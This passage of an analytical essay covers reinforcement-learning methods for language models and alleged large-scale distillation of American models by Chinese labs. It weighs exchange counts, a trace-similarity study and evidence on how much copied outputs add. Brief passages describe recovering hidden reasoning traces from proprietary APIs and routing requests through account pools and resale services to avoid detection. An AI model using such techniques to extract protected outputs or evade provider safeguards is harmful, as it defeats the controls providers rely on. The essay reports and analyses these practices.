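Suppose the ratios for a four-token answer are 2, 0.5, 1.25 and 0.8. GRPO gives the tokens four different weights, although the whole answer is as probable as before. GSPO gives every token a weight of 1.

Zheng and colleagues report that GSPO scores better than GRPO for the same compute, but they show this only as curves. They had previously kept GRPO stable by recording which experts each answer used and reusing them, which took extra memory and communication. GSPO doesn't need this. The new ratio may not be why GSPO works, though. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the whole-answer weights, kept the whole-answer clipping, and got almost the same learning curves.

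Ordinary clipping drops a token from the update once its probability has changed too much. The dropped tokens are often rare words, such as "wait", that open a new line of reasoning. MiniMax's CISPO, also from 2025, keeps these tokens in the update but caps their weight. MiniMax reported that it matched DAPO's score in half the steps. Moonshot trained Kimi k1.5, released at the same time as R1, with reinforcement learning on very long answers. To stop a few of these answers from holding up a whole batch, Moonshot paused their generation at a length limit and resumed it in the next round.

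DeepSeek has also reduced the computing resources needed to generate each attempt. When a model writes a token, its attention mechanism reads stored entries for all the earlier tokens, so long answers require a lot of computation. DeepSeek's latent attention makes each entry smaller, and its sparse attention reads only the most relevant ones. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further by merging entries. In some layers of the larger model, V4-Pro, every four tokens share one entry and the model reads the 1,024 most relevant entries, out of about 250,000 for a million-token text. In other layers, every 128 tokens share an entry and the model reads all of them, or about 7,800 for the same text. Every layer also keeps the most recent 128 tokens in full.

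DeepSeek says that at that length, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token that its predecessor V3.2 needed, and 10% of the memory for stored entries. Generating attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, so such savings partly make up for a shortage of chips. The savings are smaller for contest problems, whose traces run to thousands or tens of thousands of tokens, than for long tasks that involve tools.

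These methods save compute on work a lab already knows it wants to do. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, has complained that Chinese breakthroughs have optimised AI models without developing their underlying principles, according to AI Under Heaven. DeepSeek estimates that its V4-Pro trails the best models in reasoning by about three to six months.

### In-house teachers

A lab can make its own teachers by training several copies of a model, each in a different field. DeepSeek did this for V3.2. For V4, it fine-tuned a separate copy of the base model for each field, such as mathematics, coding or following instructions, and then trained each copy by reinforcement learning with GRPO. This produced more than ten specialists. DeepSeek then merged their skills into one student by on-policy distillation, in which the student generates the answers and a teacher scores every token.

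At each position, training reduces the difference between the student's probabilities p and the specialist's probabilities q:

D = Σᵥ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v))

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. If the student assigns two tokens probabilities of 50% each and the specialist assigns them 90% and 10%, D is 0.51. D falls to zero as the student's probabilities approach the specialist's. Reinforcement learning gives a single reward for a 10,000-token answer, while a specialist provides feedback at every token position.

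*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with alternatives on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. The study came from Peking University and Xiaomi, which makes the MiMo models. The last column of the table shows what share of the specialists' improvement over the starting model each method kept, averaged over mathematics, instructions and software.

| | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | IFBench (instructions) | SWE-bench Verified (software) | Share kept |
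|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, after SFT | 45.4% | 54.5% | 42.7% | 35.8% | 0% |
| Specialist in each field | 54.8% | 63.7% | 78.4% | 51.2% | 100% |
| On-policy distillation from the specialists | 51.5% | 65.3% | 77.9% | 50.4% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning on all fields together | 52.7% | 63.8% | 75.0% | 48.8% | 88% |
| SFT on the specialists' answers | 51.6% | 63.4% | 81.0% | 45.8% | 82% |

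The student reached its teachers' level in instructions and software after 25,000 to 30,000 answers per field, whereas joint reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000. But each specialist had already trained on 150,000 to 175,000 answers, so the lab didn't save compute overall. The approach was easier to manage, though, because separate teams can train specialists in parallel and a failed run doesn't stop the others.

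The merge mostly passes on ability that the specialists acquired through reinforcement learning. To test whether repeating the process would improve the model further, Ma and colleagues trained new mathematics and instruction specialists from the merged student, then merged those. The student's average on the two AIME papers rose from 58.4% to 59.2%, and its share of the original specialists' improvement rose from 94% to 99%. This is evidence that a lab can keep improving a model at this stage without an outside teacher, but the second round added little and left the student roughly level with the first specialists.

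Other experiments suggest that the merging method is less important. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) found that the merged student didn't beat one taught by the single best specialist and gained little of the mathematics specialist's advantage. Scaling down the feedback on instructions recovered most of the loss. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites work in which well-tuned training on the specialists' own text did as well as on-policy distillation, and combining the specialists' weights directly recovered most of the gains. If the merging method is less important, a follower's in-house teaching requires good specialists, and therefore the compute and problems to train them, but doesn't depend on one delicate technique.

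Labs have widely adopted the method. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, Zhipu's GLM-5, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash among the models whose makers used it. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists of 250 billion parameters each. Only one of these teachers is in the accelerators' memory at a time, and each answer goes to only one teacher, so adding teachers doesn't increase the computing needed for scoring.

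A frontier model sold through an API can't easily replace the specialist, because the method needs the teacher's probabilities. Even when those probabilities are available, a stronger teacher can make the student worse. Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger and better model from the same family. The student then scored 45.6% on AIME 2025 and 51.6% on AIME 2026, no better overall than before the distillation. With another version of the training formula, it scored below 1% on both. The researchers attribute these results to how differently the student and the large model behave. At the start of training, the student differed from the large model almost five times as much as from its own specialist.

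This result is little evidence of whether frontier traces help in ordinary fine-tuning, which comes earlier. The experiment also doesn't show that in-house teachers make outside text unnecessary, because its specialists started from other developers' text. The mathematics examples came mainly from an open collection that Hugging Face assembled in its project to reproduce R1, the instruction examples from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and the software examples from other open models. Cutting off API accounts wouldn't have kept any of this from the researchers, since the models and data were free to download.

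Xiaomi's much larger MiMo-V2-Flash shows the same difficulty more clearly. According to Ma and colleagues, it solved 89.3% of AIME 2025 before any specialist had taught it. The mathematics specialist solved 93.9% and the merged student 94.1%. Nearly all of the final score was therefore present after pre-training and fine-tuning, and in-house teaching added less than five points. In software the specialist added somewhat more, raising the SWE-bench Verified score from 67.8% to 74.2%. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula that can combine the teacher's feedback with a reward for the final result. This could let the student outperform its teachers, but it doesn't explain where the initial 89.3% came from.

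Lambert thinks stages like these make it harder to trace what outside text contributed. After a lab trains specialist models and merges them, little of that text may be recognisable in the final model, whether or not the lab needed it.

Labs can also use their own models for grading. For V4, DeepSeek wrote rubrics for tasks that no simple program can check. The model being trained scored the attempts against these rubrics, and reinforcement learning also improved its scoring. DeepSeek says this method needs very few human annotations. The method removes one use for a model like Claude, though a model may give high marks to the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

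### Tasks that a lab can build automatically

Training specialists requires problems with checkable results, and training agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a terminal) also requires environments for them to work in. DeepSeek runs hundreds of thousands of isolated test environments at once on a single cluster. Many of the tasks that labs build for such environments involve fixing bugs in real code repositories, and a lab can create the bugs automatically.

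*OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang et al., 2026) tested 95 sources of tasks for training small agents. The choice of source changed scores on a sample of SWE-bench Verified by up to 30 percentage points. Automatically created bugs and questions posted on Stack Exchange were among the best sources. For reinforcement learning, the best source was a set of programming-contest problems turned into short Python exercises with generated tests. Training on them raised an 8-billion-parameter model from 23.7% to 35.7% on the software tasks and from 6.7% to 13.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of hard command-line tasks.

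The model in the same study had first learned from worked examples written by Zhipu's GLM-4.7. Without those examples, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's average over three tests only from 2.7% to 3.6%, compared with 21.7% for the model that had both the examples and reinforcement learning. R1-Zero managed without worked examples, but its base model was far bigger and already solved many of its training problems. The study did not include agent training without examples on a larger model.

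The teacher doesn't have to be American, however, or the strongest available:

| Teacher | Student on SWE-bench Verified sample | Student on Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 (Zhipu) | 28.0% | 8.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 33.3% | 8.2% |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu) | 33.0% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | 21.7% | 3.8% |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the best of these models at the tasks but the worst teacher. This may be because OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning, while the Chinese models show theirs. If so, hidden traces obtained by trickery might teach better. Still, a lab such as Zhipu or Moonshot evidently has earlier models of its own that are good enough to teach a small agent. If those models learned partly from Claude, the new agent would inherit some of what they learned, but the lab would no longer need access to Claude to train it.

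Frontier models can also help train a student model without giving it outputs to imitate. Raoof and colleagues had GPT-5 attempt tasks and kept those with the longest responses, which raised the average score by about three points compared with choosing tasks at random. The student never saw GPT-5's answers. A follower could instead estimate difficulty with its own model, as Mistral did for Magistral, or reuse tasks it had selected before losing access to the frontier model.

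### What the labs disclose about their data

A lab can invent an excellent training method and apply it to a model that learned from someone else's. The methods above work the same way whoever wrote the examples that came before. Their inventors disclose quite different amounts about those examples:

| Work | What it discloses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | 17,000 mathematics questions from the web and contest sites, some of which a language model reworded | What Alibaba's base model had learned from |
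| Zheng and colleagues | Reinforcement learning began from a model already fine-tuned on cold-start data | Who wrote the cold-start data |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Broad types of pre-training text, and the fields in which specialists trained | Who wrote the specialists' fine-tuning examples |
| Ma and colleagues, on the Qwen model | A source for each field, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | Which open models wrote the software examples |
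| Ma and colleagues, on MiMo-V2-Flash | The fields in which specialists trained | Where the first fine-tuning data came from |

DeepSeek now discloses less about its training data. Its revised R1 paper explained step by step how the lab made the cold-start examples. For V4, DeepSeek calls the specialists' examples "high-quality, domain-specific data" and names no source. Raoof and colleagues complain that the V4 paper runs to more than 50 pages but covers training data in two paragraphs. DeepSeek does say that it filtered mass-produced and templated text out of its web data, because too much of it can make models worse. Such a filter would catch spam more reliably than a good ChatGPT answer pasted into a forum.

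Labs have commercial reasons to keep their training data secret, so secrecy isn't evidence of copying. The DAPO team complains that OpenAI concealed key details of o1's training, as DeepSeek did with R1's. But when a follower doesn't disclose its data, its published methods can't prove that it didn't copy. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu of copying, and all four have produced impressive research. AI Under Heaven reports that ByteDance distilled from OpenAI's products before adopting a policy in 2023 against distilling closed models. In 2025, ByteDance researchers helped invent DAPO.

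## How much frontier output followers have collected

Followers seldom disclose where their training examples come from, so most of the evidence about how much frontier text they have collected comes from the companies that own the frontier models. Those companies can count the requests that reach their models, but they can't see what a follower does with the answers. The outside evidence consists of a study of how Kimi K3 writes and a Reuters review of Chinese documents.

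### What the leading labs have reported

The early accusations included few numbers. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek in January 2025 of copying one of its models to build R1, though DeepSeek denies that R1 learned from OpenAI's reasoning examples. In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs automatically, according to Just Security. That month, Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini and blamed companies and researchers seeking a competitive edge, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

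Anthropic was the first to publish counts by lab. In February it attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mainly wanted examples of coding and tool use. DeepSeek wanted reasoning, grades, and answers to politically sensitive questions that would satisfy Chinese censors.

Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours. This fits the view that followers' progress depends on leaders' progress, because MiniMax evidently thought the newest model's answers were worth switching to immediately. It doesn't show how much worse MiniMax's model would have been if MiniMax had kept using the older model's answers.

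The September report gives much larger numbers. The daily averages in this table are simple divisions of Anthropic's totals:

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | What the lab wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million | Reasoning traces for software engineering, long tasks and low-level chip code |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 | Reasoning traces, many of them on its own customers' requests |
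| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 | Reasoning traces, including on requests from customers using coding tools |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 | Reasoning traces, grades, data filtering and new tasks |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 | Coding sessions rewritten as training data, and grades |

The totals are a poor way to rank the labs because they cover different periods. DeepSeek made about half as many exchanges as Moonshot, but in two weeks rather than three months. At that rate it would have made about 80 million in three months, though nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether it sustained the rate.

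The five totals add up to about 190 million, more than eleven times the February figure. Collection probably grew, but not necessarily by that much, because the period covered by the February report is unstated and Anthropic improved its detection between the two reports.

OpenAI's most recent accusation involves far fewer requests. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 30 September that OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, OpenAI saw up to 16,000 requests for hidden reasoning from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and later found similar prompts from more than 15,000 users. According to Infobae's *OpenAI acusa a Moonshot AI de lanzar más de 10.000 ataques* (2026), OpenAI linked only a core of the activity to people associated with Moonshot and could not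 tell whether everyone involved belonged to one group.

Most of this text probably came too late to help develop Kimi K3, though Business Today suggests that Moonshot may have used it for that. The campaign began on 1 July and peaked more than a week after K3's release on 16 July. If Moonshot was collecting training data, most of it was probably for a later model. K3 could still have learned from OpenAI text that Moonshot collected earlier.

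The advisory that three American security agencies published on 8 September covers a longer period but is less precise. According to Caixin Global, it says that six Chinese companies have extracted "billions of tokens" over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that DeepSeek allegedly collected outputs from Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok starting in late 2024, and Moonshot from Claude and GPT starting in mid-2025. The agencies also accuse StepFun, which Anthropic doesn't name.

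The advisory adds that DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost excludes the cost of data it obtained by distillation. This is a fair warning about comparing costs, but the advisory doesn't state how much of this data DeepSeek used.

Together, Anthropic and the agencies name eight Chinese labs. ByteDance isn't among them, which may be because it follows its own ban on distilling other companies' models or because nobody has detected it doing so.

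### What the labs wanted from Claude

In July, Sokhansanj had seen no evidence that anyone was obtaining the full hidden reasoning of American models. Anthropic now says that both Moonshot and DeepSeek did so. The researchers who studied Kimi K3 recovered hidden reasoning from American models themselves before the providers fixed the flaw. This gives Anthropic's claim some support because it shows that recovering it was possible in early July, but it doesn't show that any particular lab had done it.

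Alibaba turned the reasoning it collected into fine-tuning examples. Anthropic says these examples helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It doesn't explain how it knows what went into those models, so its evidence about the training is weaker than its evidence about the requests.

Several labs also used Claude for work that supports training. Zhipu had it judge other models' outputs, filter training data, write tasks, solve them and implement tests. Xiaomi used it to rebuild the software environments its customers had been working in, and then to write both sides of conversations between a developer and a model. Alibaba used it to help develop reinforcement learning environments.

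Zhipu's work on computer security combined several of these uses. Its researchers turned public records of software vulnerabilities into puzzles, then had Claude Opus 4.6 grade solutions they had collected from another American lab's best model.

These reports suggest that Lambert's doubts about frontier models as graders are too strong, at least for preparing data. They are weaker evidence against his narrower argument that grading every attempt in a large reinforcement learning run would cost too much. Anthropic says Xiaomi generated data for both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but 400,000 exchanges would cover less than a tenth of the roughly 5.3 million attempts in R1-Zero's run. They would support much more training if used to create new tasks, since a lab can train on the same task many times.

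### An exchange is not a training example

Exchange counts are a poor guide to how many examples a lab ended up with. For example, Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, but most of them were for cleaning up reasoning that Zhipu had already collected. DeepSeek used its own V3 model for a similar job when it made R1's cold-start examples, so a follower could have done much of this work with its own model.

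Moonshot's total includes some of its own customers' requests. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed these to Claude and showed customers the answers as if Kimi had written them. It relayed almost 300,000 in one ten-day period. At that rate, three months of requests would come to about 2.8 million, or 12% of Moonshot's total. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training, but Anthropic doesn't say what share.

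Tasks with many steps also inflate the number of exchanges. A coding agent sends the model a new request after each command it runs, so a task with 50 steps could produce 50 exchanges but only one training example. If all of Alibaba's exchanges came from tasks of that length, they would amount to about 3 million examples, still nearly four times as many as in R1's fine-tuning set.

The number of tokens in these exchanges is just as uncertain. If each exchange had 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, as Lambert assumes, Alibaba's contained 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, at least 75 times as many as the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3. The advisory's "billions of tokens" over "millions" of exchanges, taken literally, would suggest closer to 1,000 tokens each, or about 150 billion for Alibaba. Even that is far more than Olmo 3's fine-tuning set, so Alibaba probably discarded most of the text, unless it also used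 some in pre-training.

The counts can also understate what a lab gained, because it can translate or rephrase one answer into several examples, or use one environment for thousands of attempts. Anthropic's totals also leave out whatever it failed to detect. Anthropic gives no September figure for MiniMax, which it says set up a company to resell access to American models, or for SenseTime, which bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

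### Who did the counting, and how the accused replied

Nobody outside the leading labs can verify these totals. Anthropic said in February that it had identified the labs from technical data about the requests and, in some cases, from what other companies had seen. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. That is fairly specific evidence that employees were involved, but no outside auditor has published a review of it.

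Attributing every exchange to the right lab is harder. In September, Anthropic found that some accounts in the pools Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A resale service may serve several labs and ordinary customers at once. Anthropic says it is highly confident in its attributions, but readers can't tell how many of the 151 million exchanges it might have assigned to the wrong organisation.

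Anthropic's interest in tighter export controls is a reason to be careful about inferring that followers' progress depends on the output they collected, which the counts alone don't show. That interest doesn't suggest Anthropic invented the counts, since naming large companies with false evidence would be risky.

Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has also claimed that K3 learned from Claude Fable, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic's September report gives that claim little support. In it, Anthropic describes campaigns against its Opus models and says that the vast majority of the requests Moonshot relayed in that ten-day period went to Opus.

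None of the six companies accused in the advisory responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web, which also quotes a Chinese embassy spokesman calling the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 9 September that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

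Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. IBTimes UK notes that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data to establish later claims that DeepSeek and Moonshot trained on GPT-6 Astra. The two labs could help settle the matter by explaining where their fine-tuning examples came from, as DeepSeek did for R1's cold-start data.

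### Does Kimi K3 write like Claude?

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) looks for signs of copying in the models themselves. Researchers at the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute, MATS Research and the security company Snyk used samples of hidden reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to test how other models responded to them.

In the main test, the researchers gave Kimi K3 a problem and the first 1% of Opus's reasoning about it, which in the printed examples was often fewer than ten tokens. K3 then wrote the rest of the reasoning and the whole answer. The researchers measured how many short word sequences K3's answer shared with the beginning of Opus's answer. They repeated the test without the opening of Opus's reasoning, and also with Inkling, an open model from the American company Thinking Machines.

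One problem asked for the dimension of a curve in space. Opus's reasoning began "We have a curve". When K3 was given those four tokens, the closest of its answers began much like Opus's, with a heading about setting up and then a sentence starting "The key observation". Without them, K3 went straight to the result.

The researchers used 30 problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, half of them in science and mathematics. For each problem, they took the closest match in batches of up to 100 answers. A score of 0 means no shared sequences:

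| Model that answers | Source of the opening | Science and mathematics, without → with opening | Other subjects, without → with opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | 0.160 → 0.305 | 0.203 → 0.289 |
| Inkling | Opus 4.8 | 0.205 → 0.217 | 0.239 → 0.241 |
| Kimi K3 | Inkling | 0.337 → 0.359 | 0.263 → 0.272 |
| Inkling | Kimi K3 | 0.411 → 0.414 | 0.306 → 0.320 |

K3's answers moved closer to Opus's on 29 of the 30 problems. None of the other changes in the table was statistically significant after correcting for eight comparisons. The third row matters most, because it shows that K3 doesn't imitate just any model whose opening words it receives. But K3 and Inkling already wrote alike on the science problems, so an opening had less room to bring them closer.

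By default, K3 resembled Opus less than Inkling did. So K3 doesn't normally write like Claude, but it seems to have a Claude-like style that a few words can bring out. A model trained on text from several sources might behave this way.

K3's ordinary reasoning and a hidden GPT-5 trace printed in the paper are also both clipped, and both contain the stutter "We need need". A handful of examples can't establish much, and any training that rewards short reasoning might produce clipped prose.

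The researchers also measured how well different models could predict Opus's and Sol's hidden text. K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did much better than Inkling or DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In a third test, a short piece of Opus's reasoning made both K3 and GLM-5.2 reason more like Opus, but had no comparable effect on DeepSeek-V3.1 or Inkling.

This pattern roughly agrees with Anthropic's reports, which list Moonshot and Zhipu as collectors of reasoning traces. The reports also list DeepSeek, but the 12.1 million exchanges date from July, after V4 was available in preview and long after V3.1. The lack of a match therefore suggests that V3.1 and V4 learned little from the kind of reasoning tested, but it doesn't show whether later DeepSeek models did.

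The paper says its analysis "cannot causally establish distillation". The set of problems was small, the recovered reasoning may contain errors, and the researchers didn't control all the services that ran the models. K3 could also have picked up the style from Claude transcripts on the web, or from another model that had learned it. Still, the researchers don't sell Claude or GPT, and their results would be surprising if K3's training had included hardly any text like Opus's reasoning. The results don't show whether that text made K3 more capable or mainly changed how it writes.

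### What Chinese documents acknowledge

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for a November 2026 report published by The Straits Times. Most of these documents, unlike the leaders' accusations, come from people who did the distilling or wanted others to do it.

In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University said they chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers said they used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and Meituan, a food-delivery company, said they used GPT-4o's plans to teach a small model to coordinate several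 AI agents on programming problems.

Reuters also found that companies were developing software to automate this work and that specialist workers were preparing the material. A former Alibaba engineer said the approach is attractive because a team can pay once for an American model's answer to a hard question and then keep reusing it.

The documents are strong evidence that Chinese researchers and companies routinely use outputs from American models, but weaker evidence about the followers' best models. The named projects used thousands of examples rather than millions, mostly to add a specific skill to an existing model, and GPT-4o was no longer close to the frontier by February 2026. The projects also used the models' ordinary outputs, which Lambert would not call abuse. A lab that was secretly collecting hidden reasoning for its flagship model would be unlikely to publish a paper about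 it.

Official policy is similarly ambiguous. A Chinese national manufacturing plan from January 2026 encourages distillation for industrial uses, but government documents don't tell companies to distill American models. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended the technique to American officials and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft. One of Reuters' sources said Chinese developers have since asked their regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins, which suggests that at least some of them think the question might apply to them.

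### Text that arrives through other models

A lab can learn from Claude without querying it. When Thinking Machines launched Inkling in July, it said it had started the model's post-training with synthetic data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Asia Times. By February, Anthropic had attributed 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. If K2.5 was trained on any of them, Thinking Machines, an American company, may have picked up some of Claude's behavior through a Chinese model without appearing in Anthropic's counts.

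Thinking Machines was open about its source, which makes this one of the best-documented cases of second-hand distillation. The earlier link between Claude and K2.5 is uncertain. Inkling's weak response to Opus's reasoning suggests that little of Claude's style came through, if K2.5 had it at all. Skills might carry over better than style in the second transfer, but the similarity study didn't test that.

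People also publish records of their own work with frontier models. The researchers who tested K3 found 6,708 sessions on GitHub and Hugging Face in which Claude, GPT or Gemini models worked as agents. That is tiny compared with Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, but the search wasn't exhaustive, and any lab can download such records for free.

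## How much capability the outputs add

DeepSeek ran one of the most direct tests of what a stronger model's text adds. It took a single base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, and trained one copy by reinforcement learning alone. It trained another copy only by fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples that R1 had generated. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the scores:

| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Fine-tuning on R1's examples |
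|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 60.0% | 83.3% |
| MATH | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The copy trained on R1's outputs scored higher on every test than the copy trained on its own attempts, by about 26 points on AIME and 17 in programming. The second copy had made more than 5 million attempts, with 512 answers for each of over 10,000 updates. Using each copy's most common answer out of 64 hardly narrows the gap, so R1's examples did more than make the model's answers consistent.

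DeepSeek didn't apply reinforcement learning to the distilled model, although it expected that doing so would improve the model substantially. The table therefore probably understates what a lab could get from R1's examples. It also slightly understates what reinforcement learning can achieve, because the DAPO team later used it to reach 50% on AIME from the same base model, but most of the gap between the two methods remains.

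The teacher was DeepSeek's own model, which has 671 billion parameters, 21 times as many as the student. So the experiment measures how much a small model gains from a much stronger teacher, not how much a lab with one of the world's largest models would gain from another lab's outputs.

Larger students did better, but the improvement slowed as they approached R1's score of 79.8%. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models solved 28.9% of AIME 2024 with 1.5 billion parameters, 55.5% with 7 billion, 69.7% with 14 billion and 72.6% with 32 billion. A Llama model with 70 billion solved 70.0%. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 times as many as that Llama model, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

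### More text can add less

The number of exchanges a lab collects would be a good guide to its gains if every example added a similar amount. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, found large differences between sets of similar size. They ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a set of reasoning examples. In a typical one, they changed a single step of the process, generated 31,600 examples and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. They then combined the best choices into a much larger set, OpenThoughts3. The table compares it with their earlier sets and with AM, a set from another team that they used to train the same Qwen model:

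| Training set | Examples | AIME 2025 after training |
|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 12.7% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 25.3% |
| OpenThoughts2 | 1 million | 38.7% |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 53.3% |
| AM | 1.4 million | 28.7% |

Going from 114,000 examples to a million added 13 points. The next set was a fifth larger but added 15 points, because Guha and colleagues had improved the recipe. AM, the largest set, did little better than one with 114,000 examples. A lab that collected 151 million exchanges may therefore have gained less from them than a lab that carefully chose a million.

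The best teacher was Alibaba's QwQ-32B, although R1 scores higher on the same tests. Asking the teacher for 16 answers to each question was an effective way to enlarge a training set. None of the methods the researchers tried for removing wrong answers made a significant difference. Similarly, in the earlier experiment, a Llama model learned about as much from Claude's wrong answers as from its right ones. In both cases the student seems to have learned a way of working more than particular solutions.

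Even a very small set of reasoning traces can have a large effect. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) describes s1-32B, which its developers trained on only 1,000 questions with reasoning traces. The model beat o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27%. A model can't learn much mathematics from a thousand traces, so the training probably brought out what it had already learned in pre-training.

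Estimates of the gain also depend on who runs the tests. Guha and colleagues report that their model beat DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model by 20.5 points on GPQA Diamond. They measured DeepSeek's model at 33.2%, but DeepSeek reports 49.1%, which would reduce the lead to less than five points.

The measured gain also depends on the baseline. An article carried by both The Economist and the Hindustan Times cites a July study of a small model that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model. The small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. The article names neither the model nor the test, and 45.8% doesn't match any mathematics score that DeepSeek published for its distilled models. More importantly, the 31-point gain is measured against the same model without this training. A lab without a teacher model would use its chips for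 something else, such as reinforcement learning, which would recover part of the gain.

Anthropic says it found large gains in its own tests from fewer exchanges than the accused labs had taken. The OpenThoughts results make this plausible. But comparing the claim with the studies above would require knowing the student model's size, its score before training on the exchanges, and what reinforcement learning would have achieved with the same compute.

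### Reinforcement learning after a head start

A follower that collects a leader's traces normally goes on to train its model by reinforcement learning. What it gains is therefore the difference between reinforcement learning that starts from the traces and reinforcement learning that starts without them. Three sets of results on AIME 2024 come close to measuring this:

| Starting model | Reinforcement learning without traces first | With traces first | Source of the traces |
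|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.2% | 68.3% and 71.0% | R1 |
| Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model | 65.8% | 70.7% | Magistral Medium |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 77.9% | 79.8% | Mostly R1-Zero and later versions of the same model |

The row for Qwen combines results from different teams. The score without traces comes from *DeepMath-103K*. The other scores come from Guha and colleagues, who tested Skywork-OR1 and AceReason. The developers of those two models started with DeepSeek's distilled version of the same Qwen model and trained it further by reinforcement learning. The teams used different problems and amounts of training, so the gap of about 35 points is only a rough estimate of what the traces add. Mistral ran both versions of its experiment itself and found a gap of five points on this contest and 11 on the 2025 one.

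The gap shrinks as the models get larger, but this may be because the teacher's lead over the student shrinks too. R1 was far better than the small Qwen model could become by reinforcement learning alone. Magistral Medium scored 73.6%, only eight points more than Mistral's smaller model reached by itself. DeepSeek had no stronger model of its own to teach R1, and a score of 78% leaves little room for improvement. A follower whose best model is a few months behind Claude is probably more like Mistral's small model than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. In mathematics, a leader's traces might add several points, far fewer than the studies of small students suggest.

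Beren Millidge, whose company Zyphra also distills from other models, argues that the large gains in capability come from reinforcement learning. He cites R1-Zero and a recent Microsoft model whose developers tried to produce reasoning from scratch, though he doubts they removed every existing reasoning trace from its training text.

His argument fits R1-Zero better than it fits small models. On AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 4.4% before DeepSeek fine-tuned it on R1's examples and 38.0% after, a gain of more than 30 points. Reinforcement learning then added 9 to 13 points, bringing Skywork-OR1 to 47.3% and AceReason to 50.7%. OpenThinker3-7B, trained on OpenThoughts3, scored slightly higher than both without any reinforcement learning.

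Lambert takes a similar view of the followers' large models, but he gives no measurements in his August post on what distillation adds. His claim that distillation is becoming less important is based on his experience training open models.

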